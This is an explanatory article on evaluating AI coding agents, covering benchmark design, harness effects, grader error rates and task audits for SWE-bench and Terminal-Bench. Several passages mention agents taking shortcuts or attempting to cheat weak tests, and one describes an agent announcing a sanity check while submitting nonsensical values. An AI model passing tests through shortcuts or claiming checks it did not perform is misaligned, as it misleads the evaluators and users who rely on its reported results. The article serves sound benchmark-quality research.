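# How to evaluate AI coding agents: grading solutions, handling missing runs and making fair comparisons

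## What does an agentic coding benchmark consist of?

An agentic coding benchmark is a set of software tasks that measures how well an AI system can program by itself. The system receives a written request and access to a computer. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it stops or runs out of time, and then a program checks the resulting software. Earlier coding tests used smaller tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *SWE-bench* (2023) that most problems in HumanEval, long a standard test, need only a few lines of code, and they proposed using bugs from real projects instead.

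AI companies publish these scores when they release models, and engineers use them to choose between products (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). A score is one number, usually a percentage, but producing it takes many steps.

### One bug, from report to grade

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the invented example of a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The steps below use the same bug but follow SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose 642 tasks come from real open-source projects.

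The system gets an instruction and an environment. In this benchmark, the instruction contains a problem statement, a list of requirements and the names of any new functions or classes that the tests depend on. For the login bug, it would include the requirement that the page reject empty and missing passwords. The environment is a container, which is an isolated file system with the project's code and everything needed to run it. The code comes from the commit, or saved version of the project, just before its developers fixed the bug.

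The AI system now works in a shell, the text interface where programmers type commands. It might search for the login code, reproduce the bug, change a few lines and run the project's existing tests. When it stops, the evaluation software saves its changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed. The software applies this patch to a fresh copy of the container, adds tests that the system was not given, and runs them. One test submits an empty password and another omits the password. If both pass and older tests of the login page still pass, the software marks the task "solved". If any of these tests fails, it marks the task "not solved", with no partial credit.

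A **task** consists of an instruction, an environment, a grader and a budget. A **run** is one independent attempt at a task (many sources say "trial" or "attempt"). The **grader**, or verifier, gives the verdict on a run. Here it is test code, but it can also be a person or a language model with a scoring guide. The **budget** is what a run may use up. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task, while the original evaluation in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) stopped models after 50 turns. Most tasks also come with a **reference solution** (a "gold patch" or "oracle" in the literature), which is an answer known to pass the grader. For a real bug, this is normally the developers' own fix.

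If each task gets one run, the share of tasks solved estimates **pass@1**, the chance that a single run solves a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves it, and pass^k, as Anthropic's guide calls it, is the chance that all k do. Suppose a system solves a certain task 75% of the time and its runs are independent. With three runs, pass@k is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^k is 0.75³, or about 42%. Because the measures can differ this much for the same system and task, a percentage is hard to interpret unless the report states which one it is.

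### Why the score belongs to a system

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix the login bug, it needs software that passes its commands to the shell, returns the output, manages how much of the history the model can still read, and ends the run. This software is called the **harness**, or "scaffold". Harnesses differ a good deal. For example, mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and kills any command still running after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

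Dan and colleagues ran Inkling, a model with openly available weights, in all three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. It solved 84.1% of them under Pi and 91.6% under OpenCode. The other two models' scores differed by less than two points between their best and worst harnesses, so readers can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard harness effect. Dan and colleagues therefore report results per **system**, which they define as a model, its reasoning-effort setting and its harness. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats performance as a joint product of the model, the harness and resources such as time and memory.

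Sometimes a team wants to test a **policy**, a rule or configuration that changes how an agent works without changing the model or replacing the whole harness. For example, a policy might have the agent retry after an error, keep notes between tasks, or read extra written advice. Policy effects are often small. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports results for four model configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, each with and without a variant named Stop-and-report. The variant changed scores by between −1.50 and +2.25 percentage points, and the paper does not conclude that it is at least as good as the baseline. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, which is why much of benchmarking method concerns fair comparison.

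### Two formats: patches and end states

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, which set the pattern for grading patches. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the project's tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

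This procedure yields two kinds of test. **Fail-to-pass** tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check that the bug is gone. **Pass-to-pass** tests pass both before and after, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. A typical SWE-bench task has only a few fail-to-pass tests, plus a median of 51 tests that check existing behavior. The reference solutions change about 33 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines.

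This format is attractive because the tests already exist and people who understood the bug wrote them. Its main weakness is that those developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to make them accept every other correct one.

Contributors write the tasks by hand for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for work in a command-line terminal. The first release supplied each task with a container, a human-verified solution and a set of tests. Its tasks included building the Linux kernel from source and learning an unfamiliar encryption program from its manual. A working kernel can't easily be submitted as a patch to a codebase, so the grader checks the state of the container after the agent stops, for instance whether a file exists and has the right contents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares SWE-bench, which runs regression tests on a repository, with Terminal-Bench 2, which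 checks the resulting environment and counts a run as a success only if it earns full credit.

In both, the outcome matters, whatever the agent wrote along the way. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In an early Terminal-Bench run, the agent had to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. It looked for the peaks in the wrong units, announced a sanity check, and submitted nonsensical values, including negative amplitudes. A grader that read only the agent's commentary might have passed this solution.

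The formats have since moved closer together. From version 3.0, Terminal-Bench copies the files an agent produced from the agent's container into a second one, where the tests run. These files range from source code to database snapshots, formal proofs and CAD drawings. SWE-Bench Pro V2 similarly applies a saved patch to a clean container. Because both benchmarks grade saved output, evaluators can grade it again if they find a mistake in the tests.

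### The main versions

Both benchmarks are now families, and a score means little without the version.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | Real issues from 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 500 | Subset screened by people |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865 (731 public) | Larger changes, written requirements |
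| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | Repaired and reduced public set |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | Handwritten terminal tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder task set |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and much harder tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, new resource limits |

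In the first SWE-bench evaluation, a search program picked out some files and the model read them and wrote a patch in one go, without working as an agent. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Flaws in the tasks accounted for part of the difficulty. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that some had vague descriptions, overly specific tests or environments that were hard to set up, and that OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. It was the standard measure until the best systems had nearly saturated it and OpenAI retired it in 2026.

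Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. They noted that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks needed only one or two changed lines, and they required at least ten per task in SWE-Bench Pro. They also tried to limit contamination, the presence of tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, by choosing projects whose licenses discourage use in commercial training data, buying private code from startups, and keeping 858 tasks secret. The best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks in September 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired V2 set in Anthropic's Claude Code harness.

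The Terminal-Bench team released its first version on 19 May 2025, according to Terminal-Bench's *News* page. The later release dates in the table come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 4.0 is mostly a revision of 3.0, with a uniform limit of eight hours per run. The change from 2.1 to 3.0 was much larger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0.

### What a valid task would be

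Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one whose grader accepts every solution that does what the instruction asks and rejects all others. A grader makes a **false reject** when it fails a correct solution and a **false accept** when it passes a wrong one.

They found both in their audit of SWE-Bench Pro. One task involved a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner could not read an application's name, the instruction seemed to call for the name of its folder, so two systems returned "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the developers' fix happened to remove the ending, a detail nobody had written down. Another task was to add a cache, which stores data that a program will need again. The tests covered only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

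Benchmark makers cannot test a grader on every possible solution, so they use checks that any valid task must pass. For all 642 tasks in V2, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. This catches a broken grader, but it covers only two solutions, and the Mac task in its original form could have passed it too. Anthropic proposes that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a solution passes. It also advises suspecting the task when a strong model fails it in every one of many runs, since the task is then more likely to be broken than hard.

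Instruction writers can also close the gap between instructions and tests by stating more of what the tests will check. SWE-Bench Pro does this by providing requirements and lists of function names, but the added detail narrows what the benchmark measures. Working programmers get plenty of vague requests, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a detailed request, not whether it can work out what a vague one means.

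### Three decisions behind every score

The simplest score is the number of solved runs divided by the number of runs that count. Evaluators have to decide what qualifies as solved, which runs count, and how to treat runs that crashed or ran out of time. Before comparing two scores, they also have to decide what to hold constant.

The second decision can change a result a lot. In the V2 evaluation, 78 runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch existed at that moment, and 65 of the 78 passed. Gemini's score was 94.9%, but it would have been about 85% if they had counted every timeout as a failure.

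As for the third, Dan and colleagues gave all systems the same tasks, time limit and restricted network access, but not the same harness. Most Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex, and several others, including the open-weight model Kimi K3, ran in mini-swe-agent. The 1.9-point gap between Claude Opus 5 (99.4%) and Kimi K3 (97.5%) is therefore a difference between two systems, and the table of results doesn't show how much of it comes from the models.

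## How often do tests misjudge a solution?

Auditors of coding benchmarks have found both false rejects, which lower scores, and false accepts, which raise them. Published error rates range from a few percent to more than half, largely because some auditors counted flawed tasks, others counted misjudged solutions, and several checked only cases where they expected errors.

### How a correct solution fails

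OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates overly strict tests with a SWE-bench Verified task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task came from a user's request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, the labels that say what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. A solution that makes the diagrams show type hints without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test in the file runs.

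Strict tests can also require a message to use exact wording. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the scikit-learn library in which the issue says that the code ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass, a solution has to issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion that the system cannot see. *SWE-sweep* (2026) lists a smaller case, where a test accepts version numbers only as pairs, so a fix that returns (2, 18, 1) for version 2.18.1 fails.

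Unstated requirements cause false rejects too. One task comes from a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate issues with one function. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A misleading instruction is worse, because it directs the system away from the behavior that the tests check. If the instruction for the login bug said to show an error message on the login page, but the tests checked for a redirect to another page, a system that followed the instruction would fail.

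### How a wrong solution passes

The main cause of false accepts is low coverage, where the tests leave part of the requested behavior unchecked. For example, an issue in seaborn, a charting library, asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test used data with missing values in both. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote a patch that removed missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x has missing values.

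Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak often have the same cause. *AuraForge* (2026) examined 179 wrong verdicts by tests of security fixes and traced several kinds of error to tests written against one particular implementation. Such a test can fail other correct fixes and pass a fix that closes only the hole described in the original report.

### Studies of weak tests in SWE-bench

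OpenAI's first screening of SWE-bench, in 2024, mostly addressed false rejects. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of its three reviewers gave it a severe label. In all, it removed 68.3% of the tasks, which it thought was probably too many. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

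The developers rated how vague each description was and how unfairly the tests might reject solutions. They had no scale for tests that accept incorrect solutions and could only mention that problem in a free-text field. Weak tests were already a known concern. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that 31.08% of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench had passed weak tests.

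In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked whether the problem persisted in SWE-bench Verified, using all 877 passing patches from three systems. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their own pull request, so a patch could pass even if it broke something that another file tested. Wang and colleagues first ran all the test files, excluding unreliable tests and tests of coding style. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) and lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

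Next, the researchers looked for errors that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model the developers' patch and the system's patch, and asks for a test that only one of them passes. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Code can differ from the developers' version without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, they could not tell from the issue text or the codebase which behavior was right.

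From this sample they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that scores were 6.4 points too high (6.2 in the abstract). The 11% counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, it would rise to about 31%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 studies and audits, uses only the raw counts because the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the sample. The 7.8% is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from tests that the projects' own developers wrote.

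In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on the developers' fixes and on patches that had already passed, and reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified. For the 26 in Verified, the new tests showed that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

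They also found that the grading software misread its logs. It used text patterns to find test names, and when a log entry ran over two lines, it could record a description such as "Regression for #9362" as a test's name. Correcting this changed the recorded test lists of 271 Verified tasks and revealed 79 wrongly accepted patches. Together, the two corrections showed that 169 passing verdicts on Verified were false accepts.

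Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found a much larger number. They had language models write tests for unchecked parts of the code. The models also wrote faulty patches that could pass the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard (2,184 of 11,041).

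Some of those rejections are debatable, since tests meant to catch false accepts can easily cause false rejects. One task asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, gives a database password to another program. The developers' fix also converts the password to text first, in case it was set as a number. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but a reviewer who had read only the request might not. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 of the 500 tasks at first received new tests tied to details of the developers' fix. The *SWE-ABS* team revised or removed those tests before calculating its results.

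### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every issue they raised.

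The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Of all the tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, another 18.8% had tests for functions that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so the sample probably had a higher share of flawed tasks than the full benchmark. As Wu and colleagues note, an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

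The 82 are a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions. But their tests could easily be too weak, and consistent passes wouldn't reveal this, so the audit tells us very little about false accepts.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks during training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

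### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) gives the date of the withdrawal as 8 July 2026.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran tests and explored the code in several independent passes, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before consulting the filter's analysis. They identified 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

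Unlike the 59.4% from February, these percentages describe the whole public set, but they still depend on the filter because neither review covered the 445 tasks it had let through. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89 to make SWE-Bench Pro V2.

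Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3% by then, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were not labelled broken even in the more lenient review. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have been on broken tasks. Low test coverage probably explains some of them, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task didn't state.

Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro and reports that its graders produced 8% false accepts and 25% false rejects. Newer graders also make mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) tested DeepSWE by deleting one block of changes from the reference solutions. In 36 of 106 tasks, an incomplete patch still received full marks, although some of the deleted blocks may not have mattered. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same paper found that the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output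 that a further check confirmed was defective.

### Flawed tasks and misjudged solutions

The share of flawed tasks can be far higher than the share of solutions that the grader misjudges. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Two AI models searched for reasonable fixes that the tests would reject, and ran each one to confirm the rejection. They found one for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, although they disagreed about the verdict for 128 of these. A task counts as flawed if the tests reject even one such fix, including one that systems hardly ever write.

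In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the code. In 158 cases, the repair failed only the hidden test. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 of these and found that the agent had missed the bug in 45. Three repairs were correct but wrongly rejected by the test, which is 6% of the sample (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 16.2%). The other two were unclear.

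### What the errors do to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let b be the false-reject rate, the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the false-accept rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Correct solutions add p(1 − b) to the score and wrong ones add (1 − p)a:

observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The second form shows that the measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 10%, systems with true rates of 90% and 70% score 82% and 66%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 16. The last column of the table uses Datacurve's figures, on the assumption that they correspond to a and b.

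| True rate | Score if a = b = 0.1 | Score if a = 0.08, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 66% | 54.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 41.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 28.1% |

If a grader rejects correct solutions at the same rate as it accepts wrong ones, strong systems score too low and weak systems too high. Most of a strong system's solutions are correct, so more of them can be wrongly rejected than wrongly accepted. The opposite is true for a weak system.

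The last column conflicts with the published results. If the grader rejected a quarter of all correct solutions, even a perfect system would score only 75%, yet a model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Either Datacurve's 25% is a share of something other than correct solutions, or the grader wrongly rejected a smaller share of that model's solutions.

Most audits do not measure a and b directly. Yu, Cao and colleagues measured the share of passing patches that were wrong, which can differ greatly from a, the share of wrong patches that pass. The leading system in their study scored 78.8% on the original tests and 62.2% on the strengthened ones. If the new verdicts are right and the original tests rejected no correct patch, then 37.8% of the system's attempts were wrong, and 16.6% of its attempts were wrong but passed the original tests. That makes a about 44% (16.6/37.8), although only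 21% of the system's passing patches were wrong (16.6/78.8).

An evaluator can correct a score using the shares that audits measure. Let q be the observed score, w the share of passing runs that are wrong, and r the share of failing runs that are correct. The true rate is then q(1 − w) + (1 − q)r. If q = 80%, w = 10% and r = 20%, the true rate is 76%. Estimating both w and r requires random samples of passing and failing runs, and most of the studies above looked at only one of the two.

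### How the errors change a ranking

If a and b are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the ranking stays correct, because a system that truly solves more tasks always scores higher. If the rates differ between systems, the ranking can reverse. Suppose system A truly solves 80% of the tasks and system B 75%, and the grader rejects 10% of the correct solutions from each. If it accepts 10% of A's wrong solutions but 30% of B's, A scores 74% and B scores 75%.

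False-accept rates can differ between systems because one system might often fix only the example in the issue text, which is also the case the tests are most likely to check. False-reject rates can differ too, since a model that saw pylint's code during training may give its function the name the tests expect, `get_annotation`.

In both test-strengthening projects, the corrections lowered some leading systems' scores more than others. In *UTBoost*, Amazon Q Developer Agent originally led SWE-bench Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The corrected grading overturned seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's, which left both at 53.6%. In *SWE-ABS*, the TRAE agent with the Doubao-Seed-Code model fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stricter tests and dropped from first place to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead.

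## How is a faulty grader found and repaired?

In 2026, several teams responded to these errors by auditing benchmarks task by task, repairing many tasks and dropping others. Two of these efforts produced SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### The minimum check

The usual first check of a grader is that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* lists this among the quick tests to run on every new or changed task.

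As *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* points out, the check shows only that a passing grade is possible. Suppose the hidden test for the login bug requires an error message in the developers' exact words. The task passes the check, even though the test rejects almost every other correct fix. The task also passes if the test submits an empty password but never omits the password, and that test would accept a fix that handles only the first case.

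The check is weaker still when the expected answers come from the reference solution. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReviveBench, where agents restore old software or write programs such as circuit simulators from a specification. In one task, the reference program's logs were one cycle late compared with the specification's worked example. The program still passed because the grader compared it with its own output. The researchers noticed the error only when three models produced identical logs, all one cycle earlier than the reference.

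One team now investigates its benchmark whenever several systems agree with each other and disagree with the reference. Such agreement doesn't prove the reference is wrong. In one case, four systems agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, which was correct. The code that generated the test case had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, and the grading code had not.

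Liu and colleagues also solved every case by the method the specification prescribes and recorded the error. This revealed four tolerances that those methods could not meet. In total they logged 28 grader defects, 24 of which rejected correct work. They had first blamed the model for all but one.

A longer list of checks helps but still misses some defects. Justin Bauer of Snorkel AI, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes a process with the minimum check, a 35-point automated review, trial runs by strong agents, deliberate attempts to cheat, and human review. Bauer then studied the hardest tasks in version 3.0 and found that a small number were unsolvable, although they had passed all of these checks. In some, the instructions did not match the grader, and in others the time limit was too short.

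### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues started with the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In two preparatory rounds, they fixed 40 container images and ran an automated audit that flagged 387 tasks, which engineers then revised. They then ran two more audits to look for remaining defects.

In the artifact audit, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the developers' fix, without running any code. It looked for six patterns, including requirements that appear only in the tests and changed behavior that no test covers. A human auditor reviewed the results, which left 161 tasks flagged. Such audits depend heavily on a language model's judgment. BenchGuard, a similar tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), labels a defect "Confirmed" when the model rates its own confidence at 0.8 or more, but an expert still has to check it.

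The failure audit used actual runs, in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two harnesses. For each failure, a language model reviewed the agent's commands, patch and test log, and classified the failure as the agent's fault or the task's. It flagged a task if a patch followed a reasonable reading of the instruction but failed the tests. This produced 54 flags, 39 of them on tasks that the artifact audit had missed.

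A failure audit needs strong agents, because a weak agent rarely writes a correct solution for a bad test to reject. The same was true of CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of published papers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found 15 task errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts once the best agents scored close to 100%. They looked for signs of correct answers in failed runs and signs of skipped work in passing runs. The SWE-Bench Pro audit examined only failures, so it could not reveal false accepts.

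The two audits flagged 200 tasks between them. Twenty-three engineers checked every flag, which took 404 hours in total, or about two hours per flagged task. For each claim, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the relevant line of code. The flags on 45 tasks did not hold. In 26 of these, the AI auditor had wrongly claimed that the instruction gave away the solution.

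The engineers edited the instruction if the gap was there, and set the task aside if the gap was in the tests, the grading files or the container. For example, the original instruction for the Mac scanner task, from a project called vuls, required names "exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace", although the test expects "Sample" and not "Sample.app". The engineers left the test alone and added to the instruction that the scanner should fall back to the folder's name "with its .app extension removed", and that fields it can't read must be empty. No system had solved the original task in the earlier runs, and all five systems that tried the repaired one solved it.

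Before releasing an edited instruction, the team had a second engineer implement it without seeing the original task or the developers' fix. The edit went into the benchmark only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instruction contains enough information, at least for one competent reader. It can't detect an instruction that gives away the solution, since that would pass easily, or hidden tests that would also accept a wrong solution.

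A final review of the whole set led to edits on 340 more tasks, so the audits had missed many problems. Of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements, 94 were repaired as a result of this review and only 25 as a result of confirmed flags.

| Defect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction gives away test or solution details | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
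| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

In the largest group, 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as the scripts that run the tests and read the results, rather than to what the tests demand. The team also fixed faults in the shared grading code. In one task from the flipt project, every correct patch had to update a certain configuration file, and the hidden tests came with their own changes to the same file. The changes conflicted, so the tests could not be installed and the grader recorded a failure. The new grader first restores any file that the hidden tests will change. Such conflicts had spoiled 44 runs by two systems, and none occurred after the repair.

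The row for insufficient tests has 33 dropped tasks and one repair, because the engineers did not write new tests. V2 no longer contains the weak tests that the team found, but the remaining tests are hardly stronger than before. Each of the 642 tasks is solved by at least one leading system, which is good evidence that the graders accept correct work, but there is less evidence that they reject wrong work.

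### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Buchanan and colleagues divided their audit among three AI agents. The first collected evidence about each task from its files, logs of earlier runs and public bug reports. The second classified the defect and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. People made the final decision on every change.

The audit led to Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The audit newly identified 14 of these as faulty. Most of the other repairs came from Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that had already published a corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified.

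In 16 of the 28 tasks, the grader did not match the instruction. Another 12 cases were due to drift, where a package, website or other outside resource changed after the benchmark's release and broke the task. Eight tasks had a faulty environment, usually because the time or memory limits were too tight even for the reference solution. Some tasks had more than one defect.

These classifications involve judgment. The release announcement by Terminal-Bench (2026) reports nine cases of drift, not 12. It also says that in a task called query-optimize, the instructions specified one dialect of the SQL database language and the tests required another. But Buchanan and colleagues write that the defect was a grader that required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which was not in the instructions.

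As a test of consistency, Claude Code and Codex each audited all 89 tasks separately. They agreed on the main type of defect, or its absence, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cheaper models reached 0.55 to 0.77 on whether a task had any defect, but only 0.21 to 0.41 on whether it had drifted. The minimum check works better than any of these auditors for detecting drift, because every case of drift broke the reference solution.

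Auditors can agree and still be wrong, so Buchanan and colleagues also compared the flags with the final release. The audit flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. Its precision, the share of flagged tasks that were among the 28, was therefore 57.1%, and its recall, the share of the 28 that it flagged, was 71.4%. The true performance may be worse, because the same workflow had helped to choose the 28.

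A test on another benchmark avoids this circularity. Buchanan and colleagues ran the audit on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks, and the collection's maintainers reviewed all 34 by hand. The maintainers confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags. They also found defects the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that could give different verdicts on the same work.

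### What the repairs did to scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, and most scored higher on 2.1. By the line of best fit, a system that scored 60% on 2.0 would score about 64.5% on 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest systems scored lower on 2.1. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so a weak system would probably fail them even after the repairs.

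The order of the systems changed little. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. But the correlation covers strong and weak systems together, and repairing 28 tasks is unlikely to put a very weak system ahead of a very strong one, so the high correlation is little help in choosing between two neighbors on the leaderboard.

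Five tasks account for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. In polyglot-c-py, only the tests changed, and the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Ten tasks had lower pass rates after the repairs. The largest drop was in overfull-hbox, from 53.3% to 36.7%. Its old grader had no correct answer to compare against because of a broken build, so it accepted outputs that the new grader rejects. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since the systems attempted the tasks again.

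The defects also affected cost comparisons. In an earlier version of the paper, Buchanan and colleagues report that 28.8% of the tokens attributed to failed runs on the changed tasks were used on work verified as solvable in version 2.1.

### Change the instruction, change the tests or drop the task?

When an instruction and a test disagree, maintainers can change either one or drop the task. The projects follow different rules.

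When a test disagreed with its instruction, Dan and colleagues left the test unchanged because they thought weakening it would change what the benchmark measures. They allowed the instruction to state any behavior that a test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. If a test depended on the implementation, they dropped the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

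Buchanan and colleagues prefer to change the test so that it accepts any correct solution. They argue that putting the grader's expectations in the instruction gives the agent part of the answer, whereas a more lenient test keeps the task as hard as its contributor intended. They still changed the instructions of 11 tasks in version 2.1, along with the tests of 11, and four tasks had both changed. Z.ai had corrected the instructions of 11 tasks in its own version, and Buchanan and colleagues adopted its repair for only four of them.

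Z.ai also adapted five tasks to one harness by adding a note that the agent can't view images and shouldn't use a certain tool to read them. Version 2.1 leaves out such notes so that every system gets the same task.

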